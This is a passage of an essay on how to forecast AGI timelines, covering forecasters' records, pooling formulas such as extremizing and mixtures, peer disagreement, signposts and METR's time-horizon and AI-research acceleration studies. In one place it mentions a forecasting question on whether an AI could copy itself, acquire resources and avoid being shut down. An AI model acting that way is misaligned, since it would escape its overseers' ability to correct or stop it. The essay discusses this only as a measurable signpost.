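This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With at most 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 would usually not be statistically significant, and 38 questions, few of them about AI, measure skill only crudely. The long-run questions were also about disasters, not AGI dates. Still, a strong relationship would probably have shown up, and none did.

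A survey of 421 people bears more directly on timelines. At the start of 2025, they forecast a range of AI results for the end of that year and gave the year in which they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group, found that those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 results slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

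Epoch AI explains that some people expect AGI late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and others because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades for the second reason. Rising scores don't count against him as they would against someone who had expected them to stall. Many architectural skeptics could say the same. LeCun, for example, objects that these systems lack a world model, which no programming test would reveal.

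A forecast of AGI therefore has two parts, the time until AI masters what people now measure and the time it then needs for everything else. A forecaster's record on benchmarks tests only the first part. A question from the 2022 tournament will provide a more relevant test in 2030, when it resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' log score will be 4.61 and the experts' 2.41, where lower is better. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.1.

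### When the errors point the same way

Optimists can reasonably reply that forecasters who were merely bad at predicting AI would overestimate it about as often as they underestimated it, but most of the errors above are underestimates. People with excellent records have kept underestimating AI even after noticing the pattern. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours (at 50% success) by the end of the year. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, though the plausible range ran from 5 to 66. By March she expected over 100 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar run of models that each beat the author's expectations.

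Part of this pattern comes from when errors become visible. If a panel predicts a score for 2030 and an AI reaches it in 2026, the forecast is already known to be wrong. If progress is slower than predicted, nobody can mark the forecast wrong until 2030. Errors tallied in 2026 will therefore include too many underestimates, and several of LEAP's and Todd's misses are forecasts that AI overtook before their target dates.

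Forecasts for a fixed date that has already passed avoid the problem. The 2025 survey had five on benchmarks related to AI research.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
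| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, but two of those were almost exactly right. The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they overestimated public concern about AI. Half of them expected machines that could do every job by 2030, which made the group far more optimistic than most experts. The group was roughly right about benchmarks in 2025, which suggests that other panels made larger errors because of their own outlook, not because AI is generally impossible to forecast.

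The bias toward late dates is therefore real, but smaller than a list of overtaken forecasts suggests. Reweighting a panel can't remove this bias if nearly everyone on it predicted dates that were too late, because any weighted average of late dates is still late. The forecaster has to move the dates earlier, adjusting only the part of each date that the record covers.

Suppose a skeptic expects AI to master today's benchmarks in 8 years and then to need another 12 for abilities that no benchmark captures, which puts AGI 20 years away. If the skeptic's benchmark forecasts have typically come true in half the expected time, the corrected forecast is 4 + 12, or 16 years. Halving the whole forecast to 10 years would assume the skeptic is equally wrong about the unmeasured abilities, and the evidence on those is mixed. Revenue has grown faster than even optimists expected, but driverless cars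 have spread about as slowly as Brooks predicted.

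## Choose a formula for combining the forecasts

After correcting the individual forecasts, a forecaster still has to combine them into one. The common formulas treat minority opinions so differently that the same ten opinions can produce either a 74% or a 93% chance of AGI by a given year.

### Four formulas and one panel

Suppose ten people forecast whether AGI will arrive by a certain year. Eight say 90%, two say 10%, and all ten have equal weight.

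The median is the middle answer. With ten forecasters it is halfway between the fifth and sixth highest answers, which are both 90% here.

The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities, P = Σ w_i p_i, where p_i is a forecaster's probability and w_i is that forecaster's weight. For forecasts of 90% and 10% with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 74%.

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds, and then converts the result back into a probability:

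L = Σ w_i ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)), and P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20, and 10% has log-odds of −2.20. The weighted average is 0.8 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 2.20, or 1.32, which corresponds to odds of 3.7 to 1 and a probability of 79%.

Extremizing multiplies L by a factor greater than 1 before converting it to a probability. Doubling an L of 1.32 gives 2.64, which is odds of about 14 to 1, or 93%.

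The formulas differ even more if the two dissenters are more certain.

| Formula | Dissenters say 10% | Dissenters say 1% | Dissenters say 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 74% | 72% | 72% |
| Logarithmic pool | 79% | 70% | 48% |
| Logarithmic pool, log-odds doubled | 93% | 84% | 46% |

The median is 90% whatever the two dissenters say, and it stays there until dissenters make up half the panel. It can then change abruptly. On a panel of 11, one person switching sides could move it from 90% to 10%. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a trimmed pool, which drops some forecasts before averaging the rest. Dropping the two highest and two lowest of these ten would remove both dissenters and also give 90%.

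A linear pool always counts the minority but limits its effect. If eight of ten experts say 90%, the other two can lower the forecast no further than 72%, even if they both answer 0%. A logarithmic pool has no such limit, so a single expert who answers exactly 0% brings the forecast to 0%, even if the other nine say 90%.

Such a veto is sometimes right. One reader of the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the logarithmic pool gives about 1 in 20 million. But the tenth person could be the only one who had looked up the answer, and nobody could tell that from the forecasts alone.

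Someone who gives AGI a 0.01% chance by 2035 may have a careful argument or may just mean "no." A forecaster who uses the logarithmic pool should therefore limit how extreme any answer can be. In the study of superforecasters described below, the researchers replaced 0% with 0.1% and 100% with 99.9%.

### Why averages of good forecasts are too cautious

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give a simple example. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads, so each forecaster gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that it was the one drawn.

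If both forecasters saw the same flip, the right combined answer is 67%. If they saw different flips, each flip doubles the odds, which brings them to 4 to 1, and the right answer is 80%. The median, the linear pool and the logarithmic pool all give 67% in both cases. Choosing between 67% and 80% requires knowing how much evidence the forecasters share.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) that any weighted average of different, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and underconfident. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), they extended the result to forecasts of quantities, which would include dates. If each forecaster's range is about the right width, the pooled range is too wide. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), this underconfidence grows in proportion to how much the forecasters disagree,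 so it should be greatest on a divided panel.

These results assume that the individual forecasters are calibrated. Real experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The linear pool widens them, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain why it works so well in practice. Most of the individual experts Colson and Cooke studied were not calibrated, so a panel's average isn't necessarily too cautious.

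Extremizing is a correction for evidence that forecasters hold separately. Jonathan Baron and colleagues argued in 2014 that if everyone says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%. The right factor depends on the overlap. In the model that Satopää and colleagues used, N forecasters each have the same amount of information, and any two of them share a fraction λ of it. The factor is then roughly

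N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

This is the same formula as the one for the effective number of experts, except that it uses shared information instead of correlated errors. The factor should be somewhat larger if each forecaster has much of the relevant information.

| Information that any two forecasters share | Factor for ten forecasters | Combined forecast, eight at 90% and two at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
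| All | 1 | 79% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 92% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 97% |
| None | 10 | 99.9998% |

Doubling the log-odds amounts to assuming that any two of the ten share about 44% of their information. An overlap of 80% is more plausible, because AI experts read many of the same papers and watch the same benchmarks. Assuming 80% raises the forecast by only four points.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) shows that the correction should sometimes go the other way. Suppose two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default, using the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2) for k defaults in n past loans. Each has seen two loans, one of which they both saw. One analyst saw two defaults and says 75%, and the other saw one and says 50%, for an average of 62.5%. The shared loan must have been a default, because the first analyst saw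 only defaults. Together they know of two defaults in three loans, so the rule gives 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

Extremizing also requires a base rate. The usual formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which makes sense only if 50% was a reasonable estimate before anyone had evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two experts with separate evidence each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence triples the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3, so together their evidence multiplies the odds by nine and brings the probability to 50%. Doubling the log-odds of 25% would instead give 10%, which is the base rate the experts started from. There is no agreed base rate for AGI by 2035, so extremizing might push the forecast in the wrong direction.

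### How extremizing did in tournaments

The evidence for extremizing comes mostly from short-term questions about world events. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested an extremized logarithmic pool on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. The pool was more accurate than several widely used formulas. Given the data, any extremizing factor from about 1.2 to 3.9 was plausible.

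Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar compared ways of combining forecasts from 44 superforecasters on 123 events, 23 of which happened. The average squared error was 0.132 for the linear pool, 0.128 for the logarithmic pool, and 0.123 for a formula that estimated from the forecasts how much information people shared, then extremized accordingly. Always forecasting the overall frequency, 19%, would have scored 0.152. Extremizing helped modestly, and the researchers note that superforecasters who work in teams often need little or none of it because they have already shared what they know.

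The largest comparison, in Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), covers 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Sevilla calculated each formula's log score, both with equal weights and with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Formula | Log score, equal weights | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0.439 | 0.392 |
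| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by about 1.5 | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized away from the 36% base rate | 0.377 | 0.340 |

Lower scores are better, so the linear pool came last and extremizing from the base rate came first. However, Sevilla chose the factor of about 1.5 because it fitted these questions best, and took the 36% base rate from the questions' outcomes, so neither number was available when people made the forecasts. A larger factor can easily make a forecast less accurate. On 847 Metaculus questions, multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 gave a worse score (0.386) than not extremizing (0.370).

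Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a factor that doesn't depend on hindsight and approaches 1.73 for large groups. With a neutral starting point of 50%, it scored 0.351, about as well as the fitted factor. But Neyman explained in a comment on the article that 1.73 is the best choice against an opponent who makes the forecasters' information as unhelpful as possible, within certain limits. He advised estimating the factor from data where data exist.

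In the Metaculus comparison, favoring recent forecasts improved the linear pool's score by 0.047, about as much as switching to a logarithmic pool extremized by 1.5 did (0.048). Updating a 2024 survey of AI researchers may therefore help as much as choosing a better formula. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* likewise found that team forecasts beat prediction markets only when researchers combined recalibration with more weight on recent forecasts and on people with good records. That result doesn't isolate the effect of recalibration.

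### Different facts or different models

One question in the superforecaster data was whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali before April 10, 2013. One person might have read about the army's plans and another about politics in Paris. If they exchanged notes, both would probably move their forecasts in the same direction, and extremizing estimates where those forecasts would end up. Neyman (2024) writes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the less the forecasters' information overlaps, the more extremizing is appropriate.

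A scaling optimist and an architectural skeptic could read all of each other's papers and still disagree, because they dispute which model of the world is true. Combining their evidence doesn't produce a third model in which AGI is even more likely.

If one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which, the correct combination is an average of their probabilities, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. This follows from the ordinary rules of probability:

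P(AGI by a given year) = P(scaling suffices) × P(AGI by then, if it suffices) + P(scaling does not suffice) × P(AGI by then, if it does not)

A mixture with 80% weight on the optimists' model and 20% on the skeptics' gives 74% for the forecasts in the example, the same as the linear pool. *Forecast combinations* defines the linear pool as a mixture. The practical difference is that someone who builds a mixture keeps the two models separate and chooses their weights by argument, not by the number of experts in each camp. The forecaster can then change the weights when new evidence favors one camp, which isn't possible with only a single figure of 93%.

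The 93% is also higher than any of the ten individual forecasts. That can be reasonable when forecasters hold separate evidence for the same conclusion, but here two of the ten think the other eight are badly wrong. A reader who saw only the 93% would not know they disagreed.

Reporting 93% instead of 74% improves the log score by 0.23 if AGI arrives by the given year and worsens it by 1.36 if it doesn't. The higher figure has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 85%.

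Extremizing can still help within each camp, where people share a model but may know different facts about chips, funding or unreleased systems. With a factor of 1.5, the optimists' 90% becomes 96% and the skeptics' 10% becomes 4%, which raises the mixture from 74% to 78%. Even if the optimists moved to 100% and the skeptics to 0%, the mixture would rise only to 80%, the weight on the optimists' model. More facts about chips can't raise it above 80% unless they are also evidence about which model is right.

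### The case for extremizing a divided panel

Differences in forecasters' models can't always be separated from differences in their information. Satopää and colleagues count a forecaster's choice of what to use as part of that person's information. By this definition, two people who read the same election news have different information if one pays attention only to the economy and the other only to the candidates. Similarly, an optimist who studies scaling curves and a skeptic who studies strange failures could each have half of the relevant evidence. Their disagreement would then come from different information, even if it looked like a clash of models.

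If so, the scaling dispute calls for more extremizing than most questions. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from a close team need little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Neyman similarly suggested, in a comment on Sevilla's article, that extremizing makes less sense when forecasts are close together, because the forecasters probably know the same things. By that reasoning, a wide gap between two camps is a reason to extremize.

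The track record also supports this side, since the linear pool did worst overall on the 899 Metaculus questions, some of which must have involved rival theories. And if a panel includes someone like the tenth person in the lottery example, a mixture keeps giving that person's model a share of the forecast until somebody lowers its weight.

These are good arguments against using the linear pool by default. They are weaker for forecasts that depend on scaling, because extremizing assumes that the forecasters' evidence can be added together. A record benchmark score might raise an optimist's probability of AGI but barely change that of a skeptic who distrusts benchmarks. They would still disagree about much of the forecast if everyone had all the evidence.

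Evidence on opposite sides also cancels. If one forecaster says 90% and another says 10%, their average log-odds are zero, so the combined forecast is 50% whatever the extremizing factor. The factor matters in the eight-and-two example only because one side has six more people. If those eight learned their view from the same few scaling curves, extremizing pushes the forecast further toward that view because more people hold it, not because they have more separate evidence.

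The Metaculus comparison combines all kinds of disagreement, so it doesn't address this objection. A better test would sort resolved questions by whether forecasters disagreed over facts or over models, then compare the formulas' accuracy on each kind. If extremizing were more accurate on both, the argument for mixtures would be much weaker.

A forecaster can find out which kind of disagreement a panel has by asking the two camps to exchange their best evidence and forecast again. If the gap mostly closes, the disagreement was about facts, and the new forecasts need little extremizing because both camps now have the same evidence. If the gap remains, a mixture is the better choice. The exchange may be worthwhile in either case. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) found in *The Good Judgment Project* that teams outperformed averages of people working alone in political forecasting.

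### Averages of dates

The choice of formula matters even more for a full timeline. Suppose the optimists' median date for AGI is 2029 and the skeptics' is 2055. The average is 2042, but perhaps neither camp expects AGI to arrive around then.

The same thing happens to the whole distribution if a forecaster averages the camps' dates at each percentile.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Optimists | Skeptics | Average of the dates |
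| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2027 | 2045 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2029 | 2055 | 2042 |
| 90% | 2034 | 2070 | 2052 |

The averaged dates imply an 80% chance that AGI arrives between 2036 and 2052. But the optimists give at most a 10% chance that it arrives after 2034, and the skeptics give at most a 50% chance that it arrives before 2055. An equal mixture of the two forecasts therefore gives at most a 30% chance that it arrives between 2036 and 2052.

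The error is worst for anyone who has to prepare early. The mixture gives AGI at least a 45% chance of arriving by 2034, because the optimists have half the weight and put the chance at 90%. Averaging the dates gives a chance below 10%.

A logarithmic pool of the two distributions doesn't help, because it multiplies them, so a year gets a high probability only if neither camp has nearly ruled it out. If both distributions were bell curves of the same width, centered on 2029 and 2055, the pool would be a single bell curve centered on 2042 and no wider than either, while the mixture would keep both peaks.

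Another problem is that the logarithmic pool, when applied separately to each period, can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with three experts and three possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are that AGI arrives before 2035, between 2035 and 2050, or after 2050 or never. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The logarithmic pool gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling raises each to 33.3%, but then the chance of AGI before 2035 depends on whether the survey also asked about the other periods. The linear pool gives 33.3% either way.

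Averaging dates is still popular, partly because it needs only the percentiles that experts report. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used it to combine models of the pandemic. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) shows that averaging dates (or other quantiles) gives the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool), but always a narrower distribution. This can help when the forecasters share a model and the linear pool would be too wide.

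With real experts, however, averaging quantiles often produces too narrow a range. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies and found that a standard test at the 5% level would reject the averaged quantiles as statistically inaccurate in 28 of them. Median dates also can't be averaged when some experts don't have one. A skeptic who sees a 40% chance of AGI ever arriving has no median date, but a mixture can still include that forecast.

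Another option is to take the median of the forecasts at each date instead of the mean. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* finds that this gives better calibration when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But if a panel had eight optimists who all gave the same distribution and two skeptics who shared a different one, the median would match the optimists' distribution.

*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes a more elaborate formula, which takes a linear pool and then adjusts its shape to correct the calibration. The formula's settings have to come from past cases, and AGI forecasters have none.

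A mixture should also be reported as the chance of AGI by 2030, 2040 and 2060, rather than reduced to its median. Cutting the weight on the optimists in the table from 60% to 40% moves the median from before 2034 to after 2045, because both camps consider the years in between unlikely. The three probabilities would give a reader much more information and would change less abruptly.

### Signs of the wrong formula and a rule for choosing

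A forecaster can catch most of these mistakes by inspecting the result.

| Sign | Likely mistake | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a sizable minority changes nothing | Using the median on a divided panel | Mixture |
| One person's change from 1% to 0.01% moves the forecast by several points | Logarithmic pool with no limits | Cap extreme answers |
| The forecast is more confident than anyone on a panel split over how AI works | Extremizing across camps | Extremize only within each camp |
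| People with the same model and separate evidence all say 70%, and so does the forecast | Plain average | Extremize a little |
| The chances for separate periods don't add up to 100% | Logarithmic pool for each period | Combine whole distributions |
| The most likely year is one that nobody considers likely | Averaging dates across camps | Mixture |

The rule for choosing depends on what would happen if the forecasters shared all their evidence.

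1. If they would largely agree, use a logarithmic pool, with a cap on extreme answers. Extremize by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 if they haven't yet compared notes, and state the base rate from which the factor pushes.

2. If they would still disagree about how AI progress works, group them by model. Combine the forecasts within each group as in step 1, then mix the groups.

3. If it isn't clear which case applies, use the mixture, since unjustified extremizing costs more when it is wrong than a mixture does.

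## Set the minority's weight and revise it with evidence

A mixture needs a weight for each camp. Past disputes suggested that the architectural skeptics have a 36% chance of being right, and the 2022 survey of language researchers raised it to 40%. Whether to start at 40% depends partly on how far people should move toward the view of someone equally competent who disagrees with them, which philosophers have debated for two decades.

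### Equal weight and the quality of reasons

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have often done this and are equally reliable, but tonight one calculates that each share is $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that neither has a reason to favor their own answer, so both should consider the two answers about equally likely. Adam Elga defended a similar "equal weight view" in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). On his view, people should ask what chance they would have given themselves, before working through the problem, of being the one who was right if they and the other person disagreed. With an equally reliable peer, that chance is 50%.

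Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the reasons behind each answer. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and say 70% and 90%. If they split the difference, both will say 80%, which is no better supported than their first answers. If one peer had correctly said 30% and the other 90%, both would move to 60%, so the peer who read the evidence correctly would have to move as far as the one who misread it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is some evidence of a mistake, but thinks people should add it to the original evidence and not let it override that evidence.

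Christensen answers that someone who decides whose reasoning is better is relying on the judgment in doubt. He wants people to assess each other's reliability on grounds independent of the dispute, which is easy when they disagree about a restaurant bill but hard when they disagree about scaling. Elga himself points out that friends who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither regards the other as a peer and equal weight doesn't apply. Optimists and skeptics about scaling likewise disagree about what benchmarks measure and what intelligence is.

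A forecaster who belongs to neither camp can use both views. If the camps seem equally reliable on everything outside the dispute, equal weight gives the skeptics 50%. On Kelly's view, the forecaster should read the arguments, and can then treat their own verdict as a fallible test. Suppose people who study both sides of a technical dispute pick the right side 65% of the time. A verdict for the optimists would multiply the optimists' odds by 65/35, or 1.86, and cut the skeptics' weight from 40% to 26%. A verdict for the skeptics would raise it from 40% to 55%. But nobody has measured that 65%, and a forecaster with no background in AI may do little better than chance. The rest of this update therefore starts at 40% and relies on predictions that outsiders can check.

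### What a small weight costs

Choosing the wrong weight has a limited cost in log score. Let A and B be the probabilities that the majority's and minority's models gave to everything that happened, and let w_A and w_B be their starting weights. The mixture gave those events a probability of

M = w_A × A + w_B × B

Neither term can be negative, so M is at least w_B × B. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

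−ln M ≤ −ln B + ln(1/w_B)

The same holds for A. The mixture's total log score therefore trails any component's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that component's starting weight. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi give the general version in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006).

| Minority's starting weight | Most the mixture can lose if the majority's model is right | Most it can lose if the minority's model is right |
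| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 40% | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The limit applies to the total over any number of questions, but only if the forecaster revises the weights after every outcome. Suppose the minority starts with 10% of the weight and gives an 80% probability to each of ten events that all happen, while the majority gives each 40%. The minority's total log score is 2.23 and the majority's is 9.16. A forecaster who never changes the weights scores 8.21, while one who updates them scores 4.53, just inside the limit, and ends with 99% of the weight on the minority.

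The guarantee compares the mixture only with its own components, so if both models are bad, the mixture may be bad too. It also holds for every starting weight, so it can't be used to choose one. Giving the minority 10% adds at most 0.105 to the loss if the majority is right. But if the minority has a 40% chance of being right, the expected added loss could be as high as 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303, or 0.98, compared with 0.67 for a weight of 40%. The guarantee also applies to a crank's model. Ten cranks with 5% each would take up half of the mixture and could add 0.693 to its loss.

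The biggest limitation for AGI is that it arrives only once. The forecaster in the example recovered because ten outcomes came in a row. If AGI arrives before much else has distinguished the camps, a forecaster who gave the correct camp 10% incurs nearly the whole loss of 2.303.

### An update on the 2022 tournament

To update, the forecaster multiplies the odds between two views by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened under one view divided by its probability under the other. The AI questions in the 2022 tournament are a good exercise, with the experts representing the view that AI will progress faster and the superforecasters the view that it will progress more slowly.

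| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio for the faster view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four ratios multiply to about 65, which would raise a 50% probability for the faster view to 98.5%. This product is equivalent to the gap in log scores, since the superforecasters' total was 4.17 worse than the experts' and e^4.17 is about 65.

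Multiplying the ratios to get 65 treats the four results as independent, but they were worth closer to one or two independent results. The forecaster can reduce the update by raising 65 to a power equal to the effective number of questions divided by the actual number. If the four are worth two, the power is one half, the ratio falls to about 8, and even odds become 89%. If they are worth one, the power is one quarter, the ratio falls to about 2.8, and even odds become 74%.

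The ratio of 8 should apply only to architectural skeptics who expected slow progress on benchmarks, and many of them did not. Suppose half of the skeptics' 40% belongs to people who did, and the other half to people who expected fast progress on benchmarks but a lasting gap in other work. Dividing the first group's 20 points by 8 leaves 2.5. The second group keeps its 20 points and the optimists keep their 60, so the skeptics' share becomes 22.5/82.5, or 27%.

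This also sets a floor on the skeptics' weight of 20/80, or 25%, even if the ratio were a million. No number of records on checkable tasks, including the mathematical proofs of 2026, can lower it further unless the skeptics who expected a gap also failed to expect those results.

### Choose signposts in advance

A signpost is an observable event to which the two camps assign clearly different probabilities in advance. Three hypothetical events show why both the size of that difference and the likelihood of the event matter. In each case, the skeptics start with a weight of 40%.

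| Event | Optimists | Skeptics | Chance it happens | Skeptics' weight if it does | Skeptics' weight if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A task that divides the camps | 70% | 20% | 50% | 16% | 64% |
| A new record on some programming test | 99% | 97% | 98% | 39% | 67% |
| A spectacular breakthrough next year | 5% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% | 41% |

The first event is the best test because the forecaster will learn a lot whether or not it happens. A new programming record is nearly certain, so it would barely change the weights, even though newspapers will report it as a victory for scaling. The breakthrough would be strong evidence, but it probably won't happen, and its absence would be very weak evidence.

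In every row, multiplying each of the two possible weights by its probability and adding the results gives 40%. Forecasters can use this to check their current weights. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to favor the optimists already has a reason to favor them, and should shift weight toward them now.

Good signposts also resolve within a year or two, have different causes, and are judged by someone neither camp controls. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt checked his expectations against one such signpost in August 2025. He had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours at 50% success by then, but that didn't happen. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. Progress had sped up without a large jump, and he revised his timeline.

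A signpost is also useful only if we can still measure it. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 was a good signpost in principle, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. But AI had nearly exhausted METR's tasks by February, and the uncertainty in one model's measured horizon was wider than Cotra's range. A measurement that uncertain can't show whether the people who expected 15 hours or those who expected 40 were closer.

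### When opponents choose the signposts together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a test together. Its 22 participants spent weeks discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance at 20%, while the skeptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for signposts, which were questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most.

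Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of 20.

This result still ruled out some explanations. The institute concluded that the groups broadly understood each other's arguments and that they disagreed mostly because of different long-term expectations and general outlooks. Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100, so they disagreed about what would happen after that. Their forecasts were also closer over longer periods. The skeptics put the chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and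 the concerned group at 40%.

The scaling dispute should be easier to settle, because optimists and skeptics disagree about what AI will be able to do in the next few years. Still, a forecaster shouldn't count on signposts to settle it by 2030. If one of the best questions in a long, well-run collaboration closed 5% of a gap, a few hastily chosen signposts may do no better.

### METR's time horizons and judgment tasks

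Evidence for both sides appeared in late 2026, some of it in the same publication. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's time horizon plot with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

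Optimists predicted that test scores would keep rising, and so did skeptics who expected AI to fall short elsewhere. Only the skeptics who expected scores to stall were wrong, so the result is weak evidence for or against the other skeptics' views.

The growth rate is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,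 and some of the early growth required less improvement than it seemed to. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily, so recent doublings are harder to dismiss.

METR's new judgment tasks are more informative about scaling. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and it is hard to check a choice of research direction that way. Skeptics who expected a lasting gap had predicted this kind of weakness.

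But the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both results can be true if METR sets a lower bar for a competent design than for one it would use. The improvement favors the optimists, who would have expected judgment to lag behind programming and then improve, but the absolute level favors the skeptics. Skeptics might reasonably have given this combination a 70% chance and optimists 50%, which makes it a mild update toward the skeptics.

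### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR also studied whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

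The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the earlier pace.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her argument uses effective compute, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the extra computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model with older algorithms.

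1. Growth in effective compute comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

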